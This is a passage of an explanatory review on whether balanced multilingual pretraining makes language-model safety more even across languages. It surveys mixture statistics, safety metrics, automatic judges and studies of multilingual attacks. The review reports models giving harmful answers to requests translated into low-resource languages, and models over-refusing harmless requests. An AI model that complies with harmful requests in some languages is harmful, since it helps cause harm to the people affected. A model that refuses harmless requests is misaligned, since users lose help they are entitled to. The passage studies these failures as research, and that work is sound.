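# Does balanced multilingual pretraining make a language model's safety more even across languages?

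## The question and what counts as a balanced pretraining mixture

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but this training works unevenly across languages. Many models refuse a harmful request in English and answer the same request in Swahili or Bengali. Researchers disagree about the cause.

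One explanation for uneven safety across languages is the pretraining text, which is usually mostly English. On this view, the model learns to understand harmful requests better in English than in other languages, so a model pretrained on a more even mixture should be safer across languages, even with the same safety training. A competing explanation is the safety training itself, which is also mostly in English. Its supporters argue that adding good safety examples in the missing languages will close most of the gap, whatever the pretraining mixture. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies, blame both the uneven pretraining text and the scarcity of safety data from native speakers, and they recommend work on each.

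The answer affects how much training a developer has to repeat to make safety more even. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI took about 56 days to train the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, with about 47 days for the first stage and about nine for everything afterwards. A developer who believes the language mixture is at fault has to repeat the first stage, while one who holds the rival view can add safety examples and repeat only the shorter, later training.

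The first reports of the gap date from 2023. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong and colleagues found that harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages (languages with little digital text) and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones, while Deng and colleagues found harmful output about three times as likely in the low-resource group. Studies from 2026 still find a gap, though often a smaller one. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 harmful requests in five languages and to none of 75 in English. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because with only 75 English requests the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, and the other requests were machine translations. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also reports rates that differ markedly between languages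 for several leading open models.

### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model goes through trillions of tokens, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, pretraining minimises

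L = −(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. The sum has one term for each token. A language that supplies 1% of the tokens therefore supplies 1% of the terms, which is the simplest reason to think that the pretraining mixture (the shares of each language in this text) could shape what a model learns.

A pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world but, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) notes, it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do both. Meta's post-training has several rounds, each with two steps that most developers use in some form.

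Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests paired with the desired answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the answer's tokens. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with written refusals.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred to the other. Let r(y) be the log-probability that the model now gives to answer y, minus the log-probability that it gave to y before this step began. For each pair, DPO minimises

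−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In a safety pair for a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Developers also need harmless requests with helpful answers in the set, since a model that sees too many refusals may slide into over-refusal, that is, refusing requests that do no harm.

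Neither formula includes a term for language. Training on a refusal in English changes parameters that the model also uses for Swahili, so some of the effect may carry over. The dispute is largely about how much carries over and whether the pretraining mixture affects this.

Pretraining and post-training are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token stage between the main run and post-training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they did something similar on a smaller scale for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, by including example tasks and instructions in several languages in the last stage of pretraining. Anyone crediting a result to pretraining therefore has to check what went into these late stages.

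### The comparison that would separate the views

The cleanest test would compare two models of the same design and size, trained on the same number of tokens, one mostly on English and the other on a balanced mixture. Both would then get identical safety data. The experimenter would measure each model's attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it answers with unsafe content, in English and in other languages. The safety gap is the rate in other languages minus the rate in English, in percentage points. The balanced model should have the smaller gap if the pretraining view is right, and the two gaps should be about equal if the rival view is right.

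It would help to repeat the test with safety data in many languages, which makes four models, since each of the two pretraining mixtures is combined with English-only and with multilingual safety data. On the rival view, the gap should shrink when the safety data becomes multilingual and barely change when the mixture does. The effect of balance might also depend on the safety data, a possibility neither view states very clearly. With English-only safety data, safety in Swahili depends entirely on carry-over from English, so balance might matter a lot. Once the safety data includes Swahili, much less has to carry over, and the same difference in balance might have little visible effect. An experiment with only one kind of safety data could not distinguish this possibility from a general effect of pretraining.

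Models that anyone can download differ in more than their pretraining mixture. The developers of Apertus and Olmo 3 chose opposite language policies, and both published their data and methods. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues also post-trained Apertus on data in 149 languages. A difference in safety between the two models could come from pretraining, post-training, or their different sizes and token totals.

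### Defining balance

Suppose a pretraining mixture contains K languages, and language i has a share pᵢ of the tokens, excluding computer code. The mixture is perfectly balanced when every share equals 1/K. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ with natural logarithms, measures how even the shares are. It is easier to picture as e^H, the effective number of languages, which is the number of equally large languages that would give the same entropy. This number ranges from 1, when one language has all the tokens, to K, when the shares are equal. Of two mixtures over the same languages, the one with the higher e^H is more balanced.

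Perfect balance is rare because the supply of text is so unequal. Developers who want to move towards it often use a sampling rule with one adjustable number, α:

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α, or for short pᵢ ∝ nᵢ^α,

where nᵢ is the number of tokens available in language i. The ratio between two shares is then (nᵢ/nⱼ)^α. At α = 1 each language keeps the share that it has in the available text, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. Values in between shrink the differences without removing them.

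The table shows a hypothetical training run of 1,000 billion tokens on three languages, which have 1,000 billion, 10 billion and 0.1 billion tokens of available text. It gives each language's share of the run and, in brackets, how many times the run would go through that language's text.

| Available text | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion tokens | 99.0% (0.99 times) | 90.1% (0.9 times) | 33.3% (0.33 times) |
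| 10 billion tokens | 0.99% (0.99 times) | 9.0% (9 times) | 33.3% (33 times) |
| 0.1 billion tokens | 0.0099% (0.99 times) | 0.90% (90 times) | 33.3% (3,333 times) |
| Effective number of languages | 1.06 | 1.42 | 3 |

At α = 0.5, the smallest language has about ninety times its natural share, but one language still makes up nine tenths of the mixture. At α = 0, all languages have equal shares, but the training run would be impractical because it would go through the smallest language's text more than three thousand times while leaving two thirds of the largest language's text unused.

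The need to repeat text limits how balanced a mixture can be in practice. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that repeating documents more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns, and in their own mixture they avoided repeating any kind of text more than about four to seven times. With a limit of seven, α in the example could not fall below about 0.79, and the smallest language would get 0.07% of the tokens. To give it a larger share, a developer would have to find or produce more text in that language, or train on fewer tokens overall.

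### What a share leaves out

A language's share of the pretraining mixture doesn't show how much text in that language the model was trained on. One per cent is 150 billion tokens in a 15-trillion-token run, but one billion in a 100-billion-token run. Those billion tokens may all be different text, or they may be 100 million tokens used ten times. A mixture table can give both cases the same entry, though the model would presumably learn different amounts about the language from each.

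The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, distorts the figures further. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that ChatGPT needs more tokens to encode the same content in scripts with fewer resources. Token counts therefore overstate the amount of text in languages whose words are split into more tokens. If a tokenizer uses four tokens per word for one language and 1.5 for another, a billion tokens contain 250 million words in the first language and about 670 million in the second.

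Token counts depend on the tokenizer, even for English. Meta's newer tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2's, so the same English text now takes about a fifth fewer tokens. This change would slightly lower the English share of a mixture measured in tokens, although the text stayed the same. Meta also added 28,000 tokens to the vocabulary for other languages, which tends to raise the English share by reducing the number of tokens those languages need.

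Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the fairness of four tokenizers across 55 languages. One of their measures was the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is zero when the same content takes the same number of tokens in every language. For Apertus, they chose the tokenizer of the Mistral-Nemo model, which had the lowest Gini coefficient. When Apertus is compared with a model that uses another tokenizer, equal token counts in a given language may not mean equal amounts of text. Counting bytes avoids this problem but introduces another bias, since a Hindi letter takes three bytes in the usual encoding and an English letter takes one.

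The text that makes up each language's share also varies in quality. In Apertus, the filter for high-quality text covered only the 20 non-English languages with the most data, and the filter for toxic text covered nine languages, including English. Text in the other languages went in mostly as it came from the web. This could make the model either more or less safe, because unfiltered text gives it more harmful material but also more examples of what such material looks like.

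### Three disclosed mixtures

The pretraining mixtures of Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 cover most of the range from multilingual to English-only, and each model's technical report gives enough detail to estimate how much non-English text the mixture contained.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Non-English share | Non-English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | about 40% | about 6 trillion |
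| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 8% | about 1.25 trillion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | near zero by design | no measured figure |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | near zero by design | no measured figure |

Apertus is a multilingual-first model, meaning its developers deliberately gave languages other than English a large part of the pretraining mixture. The text covers 1,811 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the non-English share at about 40%, or 6 trillion tokens. They also list how much text of each kind was available at each of five stages of pretraining. If each stage drew on its sources in proportion to their size, the non-English total comes to about 5.8 trillion tokens, close to the reported figure. On the same assumption, the non-English share fell from about 41% at the start to around a third at the end, because the developers turned towards code, mathematics and carefully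 selected English late in pretraining.

By the strict definition, Apertus is far from balanced. Equal division among 1,811 languages would give each about 0.055%, and English has roughly a thousand times that. The developers changed the split between English and the other languages but kept the others at their natural frequency, which amounts to α = 1 within that group. In the first three stages, they kept the best third of the text in the 20 languages with the most text and a random third in all the others, so that the proportions would stay as they were on the web. Each of those stages therefore left out two thirds of the available text even in languages that had little to begin with.

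Llama 3.1 is English-centric, meaning that most of its pretraining text is English, although Meta built it to handle at least eight languages. Its mixture is roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The multilingual text amounts to about 1.25 trillion of the 15.6 trillion tokens. Excluding the code, mathematics and reasoning data raises the multilingual share to about 14%. Meta chose the amount of multilingual text by experiment, weighing performance on English benchmarks against performance on multilingual ones. Its report calls the whole corpus "multilingual", a label that doesn't show how much of the text is in languages other than English.

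Olmo 3 is the closest of these to an English-only model. Ettinger and colleagues ran a language classifier over every web page and kept only those that contained English text. They also filtered academic PDFs for English and used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. Some text in other languages still remains, since a page with English text can also hold a paragraph in Spanish. The first language filter on the PDFs also missed some non-English documents, which a later filter had to catch. Peppin and colleagues note that many web datasets that pass for monolingual include other languages. Even if only 0.1% of the Olmo 3 mixture were in another language, the 7-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 5.9 billion tokens of it.

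Assuming proportional sampling, the multilingual-first Apertus trained on about 8.4 trillion tokens of English web text, which is more than the entire mixture of the English-only Olmo 3. If Apertus turned out to be less safe in English, a shortage of English text would therefore be a poor explanation, though English did share the model's capacity with 1,810 other languages.

### More Swahili in the less balanced model

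The same thing can happen with a low-resource language, where it is a bigger problem for the definition. An English-centric model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which one in ten thousand is Swahili, would train on 1.56 billion Swahili tokens. A small model trained on 100 billion tokens, divided equally among 100 languages, would train on 1 billion. (Both Swahili shares are invented for this example.) Swahili's share is a hundred times greater in the small model, but the large model trains on over 50% more Swahili.

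The details could reverse this ordering. If the large model's tokenizer was built around English and uses twice as many tokens for the same Swahili sentence, its 1.56 billion tokens hold only as much text as 780 million of the small model's. But the small model's billion tokens may be 250 million tokens repeated four times. Comparing the two models' Swahili training therefore requires knowing tokenizer efficiency and repetition, which Swahili's share of the mixture doesn't show.

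Balance describes how the text is divided among languages, so the small model is balanced and the large one is not. The example separates two claims that supporters of the pretraining view tend to treat as one. The first is that safety in Swahili depends on how well the model knows Swahili. If so, the amount of distinct Swahili text should matter most, and a developer could help by training on more of everything. The second is that a dominant language shapes how a model represents all the others. If so, Swahili's share of the text should matter, and a bigger run with the same lopsided mixture would not help. Only the second claim is strictly about balance. An experimenter could test it by holding the amount of Swahili fixed and varying the amount of English.

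### Common Crawl as a stand-in

Training data is rarely documented as fully as it is for Apertus and Olmo 3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers who release a model's parameters often reveal very little about its training data beyond the number of tokens. Peppin and colleagues say that developers do not routinely list even the languages a model supports, and such lists can mislead. Mistral, for example, claims only a handful of languages, but multilingual users rely heavily on its models.

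When a model's pretraining mixture is unknown, researchers tend to estimate a language's share of it roughly from that language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They then use these shares to sort languages into resource tiers. Several studies define a low-resource language as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Studies often report results by tier. For example, *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports attack success for each tier and the difference from English.

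Ranking languages by how much text they have on the web is reasonable within one model, since a language that is scarce on the web is probably scarce in the mixture too, but the ranking is crude. Peppin and colleagues stress that being low-resource also reflects a lack of computing power, researchers and institutional support, and that the amount of data in a language is out of proportion to its number of speakers. A difference in safety between tiers might therefore come from poor machine translation of the test requests, or from missing safety data, as easily as from pretraining.

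A language's share of Common Crawl can't be used to compare models' pretraining mixtures, because it is the same for every model. Apertus and Olmo 3 both drew most of their text from Common Crawl, but about 40% of Apertus's mixture is non-English, and almost none of Olmo 3's is. Finding more unsafe answers in lower tiers shows that safety differs between languages, but not whether a more balanced mixture would have helped. Testing that requires models whose mixtures are known to differ.

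## What uniform safety across languages means and how it is measured

Comparing models with different pretraining mixtures requires a safety score for each model in each language and a measure of how much those scores differ across languages. The choice of score and the choice of measure can both change which model looks more even.

### Scoring answers in one language

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. This rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three models 280 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. In Hindi, the models refused 43.8% of the prompts on average and gave harmful answers to 6.1%, which leaves about half unclassified. Some unclassified responses were off topic. When asked in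 Kannada how to write a phishing email that would get people's passwords, one model replied with a few facts about the Kannada language. In English, the models refused 39.3% and gave harmful answers to 4.7%, which leaves 56% unclassified. This share is larger than in Hindi, which counts against Shukla and colleagues' interpretation of the large unclassified share as a breakdown of safety outside English.

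The harmful rate among relevant answers excludes off-topic replies. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers, 30 refusals and 60 irrelevant replies to 100 harmful requests, its attack success rate is 10%, but its harmful rate among relevant answers is 10 out of 40, or 25%. A refusal counts as relevant if it responds to the request, but a reply saying that the model can't read the language doesn't count. A weakness of this measure is that the requests a model understands in a low-resource language may be the simpler ones.

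None of these rates can distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. That takes harmless requests and the over-refusal rate, the share of them that the model refuses. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, combine the two kinds of refusal into selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

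A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100 percentage points. Aziz and colleagues also report the two rates separately, because fewer refusals of harmful requests in one language could just mean that the model follows instructions badly in that language.

Over-refusal can vary between languages as much as unsafe answers do. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a harmless task, rewriting hateful sentences without the hate. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish sentences, while GPT-4o-mini refused as few as 0.44% of the Chinese ones. However, each language had its own dataset, so differences between the sentences may explain part of the gap. Writing prompts that everyone accepts as harmless is also hard. Human raters in *How I Aligned Your Model* agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels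 but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as over-refusal there may be reasonable.

### Summarising the gap

The safety gap, as defined earlier, is the difference between two attack success rates, which can also be compared as a ratio. Two other measures use the rates for individual languages. The spread is the highest rate minus the lowest, and the worst case is the highest rate.

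These can rank real models differently. On one of the two test sets in *How I Aligned Your Model*, Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of the original English prompts and 3.2% of the translated ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B went from 2.8% to 10.7%. Gemma is slightly less even by the ratio (4.0 against 3.8) and much more even by the difference (2.4 points against 7.9). Llama-3.3-70B went from 6.7% down to 5.6%, so its gap is negative, yet it gave unsafe answers more often than Gemma both in English and in translation. (The translated prompts had also gone through a rewriting step that the English originals had not, so translation may not explain all of these differences.)

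Ratios become unstable when English rates are close to zero. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the small Llama model gave no unsafe answers in English, so the ratio is undefined. One unsafe answer in English would have made it 7, and two would have made it 3.5.

The spread has the opposite problem because it tends to grow with the number of languages. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 5% in every language, and an experimenter tests it on 200 prompts in each. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 percentage points over six languages and about 7 over 60. Spreads from benchmarks with different numbers of languages therefore can't be compared without a correction.

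### Four constructed models

The four models in the table are hypothetical and show which behavior scores well on each measure. Each model gets 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of English, Hindi and Swahili. One model fails to understand most Swahili and gives irrelevant replies to 90 of the harmful Swahili requests. Every other reply to a harmful request is either a refusal or unsafe. Cells with three numbers give the results for English, Hindi and Swahili, in that order.

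| Measure | Evenly safe | Evenly unsafe | Safe in English only | Fails to understand Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (%) | 98, 96, 94 | 40, 40, 39 | 98, 70, 40 | 98, 96, 7 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 2, 4, 6 | 60, 60, 61 | 2, 30, 60 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Harmful rate among relevant answers (%) | 2, 4, 6 | 60, 60, 61 | 2, 30, 60 | 2, 4, 30 |
| Over-refusal (%) | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 6 |
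| Selectivity (points) | 93, 91, 89 | 35, 35, 34 | 93, 65, 35 | 93, 91, 1 |
| Gap as a difference (points) | 3 | 0.5 | 43 | 1.5 |
| Gap as a ratio | 2.5 | 1.01 | 22.5 | 1.75 |
| Spread (points) | 4 | 1 | 58 | 2 |
| Worst case (%) | 6 | 61 | 60 | 4 |

The last four rows use the attack success rate, and the evenly safe model does not score best on any of them. The evenly unsafe model has the smallest difference, ratio and spread. The model that fails to understand Swahili has the lowest worst case and beats the evenly safe model on all four measures. Its problems are visible only in the other measures, which show that it refuses harmful and harmless Swahili requests about equally often and that 30% of its few relevant answers are harmful.

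"Uniform safety" should refer only to the evenly safe model, which in every language understands the requests, refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Taken literally, "uniform" describes the evenly unsafe model best, but nobody in the dispute over pretraining wants a model that is equally dangerous everywhere. In the table's terms, the evenly safe model has high selectivity even in its weakest language, and a low worst case when only relevant answers count. The gap is still the right measure of whether a balanced mixture makes languages more alike, but it has to appear next to the rates themselves, because a developer can also shrink it by making the model less safe in English.

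### Incomprehension mistaken for safety

Real models can also fail to understand Swahili. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. A model could fetch the page or decline, and the researchers scored the answers it wrote after fetching. In a separate test without web access, they asked the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly identified the goals of 99.2% of English requests but 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

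Those four models also seemed safer in the low-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.0% in English to 10.8% in Swahili. But the estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the harmful rate changed little on requests the models had understood (67.9% in English, 71.0% in the low-resource languages) and fell on those they had not (63.8% to 53.7%). Nawal and colleagues used an automatic classifier, with no human check, to separate refusals from unusable answers, and they measured comprehension on separate outputs. The results therefore show only an association, though it is what we would expect if the models seemed safer because they didn't understand the requests.

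The same study found a different failure in four commercial models, which were worse at telling which requests to turn down in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they were not more willing to fetch pages in general when the request was in Igbo. If declining to fetch counts as refusing, their selectivity fell from 56.5 points in English to 22.0 in Igbo.

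Some harms depend directly on a model's skill in the language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it would have scored as safer in Yoruba on a test of copyright violations. The study dropped those prompts from its results.

Measuring only attack success can bias a comparison against balanced pretraining. A balanced mixture should improve a model's Swahili. If a model that used to reply with nonsense now understands harmful requests and answers some of them, its attack success rate goes up, even if it refuses a larger share of the requests it understands than before.

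### Separating the model from the prompt

An attack success rate depends on the model's caution, the difficulty of the prompts and the effects of the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated language models as the pupils and safe answers as right answers.

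Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five families, most of them at four settings of the randomness in their output, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded them, and the researchers reduced its grades to safe or unsafe. They then fitted this equation for configuration j, prompt i and language L:

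P(safe) = σ(α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L)]).

As in the DPO formula, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. θ is the configuration's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in language L than in English. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the extra difficulty of language L as a whole. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

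The remaining term, τ, measures bias in a prompt, which is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language after accounting for the configuration, the English prompt and the language. If α is 1 and the other terms in the square brackets add up to 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88% when τ is 0, 73% when τ is 1 and 27% when τ is 3.

The data alone can't determine τ, because raising τ for every prompt in Swahili and lowering γ by the same amount would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also pulled the other values towards zero unless the data strongly favoured a different value. The estimates depend partly on these choices, but were fairly stable when the researchers split the data in half.

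In this equation τ and γ are the same for all configurations, so a difference between two models' language mixtures could affect only δ. If every model had the same lopsided mixture, its effect would probably be included in γ, along with anything else that makes a language difficult. The study did not compare mixtures, so it doesn't show how much of either term comes from pretraining.

Its most surprising result is that English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, below low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many of the configurations are the same model at different settings, so the count of 22 overstates how varied the evidence is, but an analysis with one configuration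 per model gave a similar share, six of 16.

Failure to understand the questions doesn't seem to explain the reversal in Grok. An automatic check found signs of misunderstanding in about 4% of Grok's Javanese answers and in fewer answers in the other languages it covered. Excluding those answers and blocked ones raised the Javanese attack success rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six points below English. But the check accepted any reply that engaged with the content, so it would have passed a fluent answer to a misunderstood question.

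On a second benchmark, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than on the first benchmark. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one set of prompts, although which models show it depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues propose no mechanism for it, but it shows that English is not every model's safest language.

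### Translated prompts and local ones

Most multilingual safety tests consist of translated English prompts, and a bad translation can create a gap in measured safety between languages. MultiJail's Bengali translation turned a prompt about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up. Warming up a car is harmless, but the judge marked 57% of the answers unsafe, and the prompt's τ of 8.2 was one of the highest in the study. Another Bengali prompt asked about selling medicine, rather than drugs, to children. A bad translation can also hide a gap when a model gives a harmless answer to a garbled question and the judge counts it as safe.

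Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ between prompts. It mattered more among the highest values. Six of the top 50 involved severe mistranslations, while Zhang and colleagues would have expected about two by chance. Nawal and colleagues also found that translation had a modest effect. Across their ten models, requests in Igbo led to fetching 27.5 points more often than requests in English. The gap fell to 23.3 points when they kept only translations that passed their strictest check.

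An accurately translated prompt can still test a model differently from the original. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt asked in Bengali for an American politician's Social Security number, a kind of identifier that some countries don't have. Similar differences occur outside safety tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 48.3% of the questions in a mathematics test and 31.8% in a general knowledge test differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, for models of equal ability.

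Lemofouet and colleagues stress in their review that translated prompts also leave out harms that exist only locally. Prompts written by native speakers would cover these harms, but they usually have no English counterpart, so a gap measured with them may reflect differences between the questions as well as the languages. A compromise is to replace the details in translated prompts with local ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, this exposed some failures that translation had missed, but on one of the two test sets the average attack success rate was lower with local details for seven of the eight models. The set of localised prompts was much smaller because local details don't fit every prompt. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also found no consistent effect when they compared literal and localised prompts in four African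 languages, though they measured the models' internal activations, not their answers.

### Automatic judges

A test with thousands of answers in many languages usually relies on another language model to grade them. If the judge makes different mistakes in different languages, it can produce a gap by itself. Let A be the true attack success rate, m the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. The measured rate is

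A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f.

Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 10% in both English and Swahili. If the judge misses 5% of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured rate is 11.3%. If it misses the same share in Swahili but wrongly flags 8% of safe answers, the measured rate there is 16.7%, a gap of 5.4 points even though the true rates are equal. If it instead misses 40% of unsafe answers in Swahili and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured rate is 7.8%, and Swahili looks safer than English. False alarms matter most for fairly safe models, because nearly all of their answers are safe and could be wrongly flagged.

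Automatic judges seem to be less reliable in some languages with little text. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of answers in most languages, but noticeably less often in Igbo. One of the studies covered by *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that agreement with humans was lower when a judge scored a single answer, as safety tests normally require, than when it compared two, especially in Bengali and Odia.

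Judges can also agree often by chance. Two judges who each mark a random 95% of answers as safe will agree on about 90% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the average kappa between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and 1 in Swahili. These figures are rough because the study used only 30 answers per language, and machine translation for most of them.

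The choice of judge can change the results even when agreement is good. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the measured attack success rate of GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Some gaps between languages are no larger than this 3.1-point difference. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used agreed with humans on 92.5% of a sample of 600 answers, but its errors were mostly in the other direction. It labeled non-refusals as refusals more often than it missed real refusals.

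### The minimum a fair comparison must report

A comparison between a balanced model and an English-centric one has to include both harmful and harmless prompts in every language, or over-refusal can be mistaken for safety. It also has to report how many answers were relevant, since the balanced model may understand more of the requests. It has to give the results and the number of prompts for each language separately, because an average can hide a language in which the model is unsafe. Readers can calculate every measure in the table of constructed models from four counts: refusals, unsafe answers and irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts, and refusals of the harmless ones. They need these counts because they can't calculate the other measures from an average attack success rate.

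## The argument that the safety gap begins in pretraining

Much of the case for the pretraining view goes back to *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers trained a small model on the same safety examples in ten languages. The training worked less well in the five languages with little available text, and they concluded that the obstacle lay in pretraining. The models are now old, and later work has had more success with multilingual safety data, but other researchers still repeat the paper's figures.

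### The experiment

Shen and colleagues first measured the gap in GPT-4. They translated a published set of harmful English prompts with NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. GPT-4 then graded each answer as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. The following rate is the share of answers that are relevant, and the harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that are harmful. In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%.

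To look for the cause, they needed a model they could train themselves, so they chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Their safety data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of English requests with pairs of answers, each pair marked with the answer people preferred. They translated it into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu), then used the merged data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

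Next they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older relative of DPO that needs a second model. This reward model learns to give each answer y a score R(y) by minimising −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) over the pairs. The language model then learns to write answers with a high value of

R(y) − β r(y),

where r(y), as in the DPO formula, is the change in the answer's log-probability, here since SFT.

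The table compares these two models with the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, and with the official chat version, which Meta trained for safety. The gap is the low-resource average minus the high-resource average, and the five high-resource languages include English.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Gap (points) | Following rate, high-resource (%) | Following rate, low-resource (%) |
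|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Official chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match these rates. For the high-resource languages it gives falls of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points, which come from subtracting from 80.4, the low-resource starting rate. Subtracting from the high-resource starting rate, 77.4, gives 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, still cites reductions of about 45% and 20% for the chat model, although the correct falls are 41.8 and 23.4 points. *LSR* also takes the figures as a sign that safety training favours high-resource languages, which is closer to the rival view than to Shen and colleagues' own conclusion.

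### The inference

The argument has three premises:

1. Before safety training, Llama 2 is about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages.
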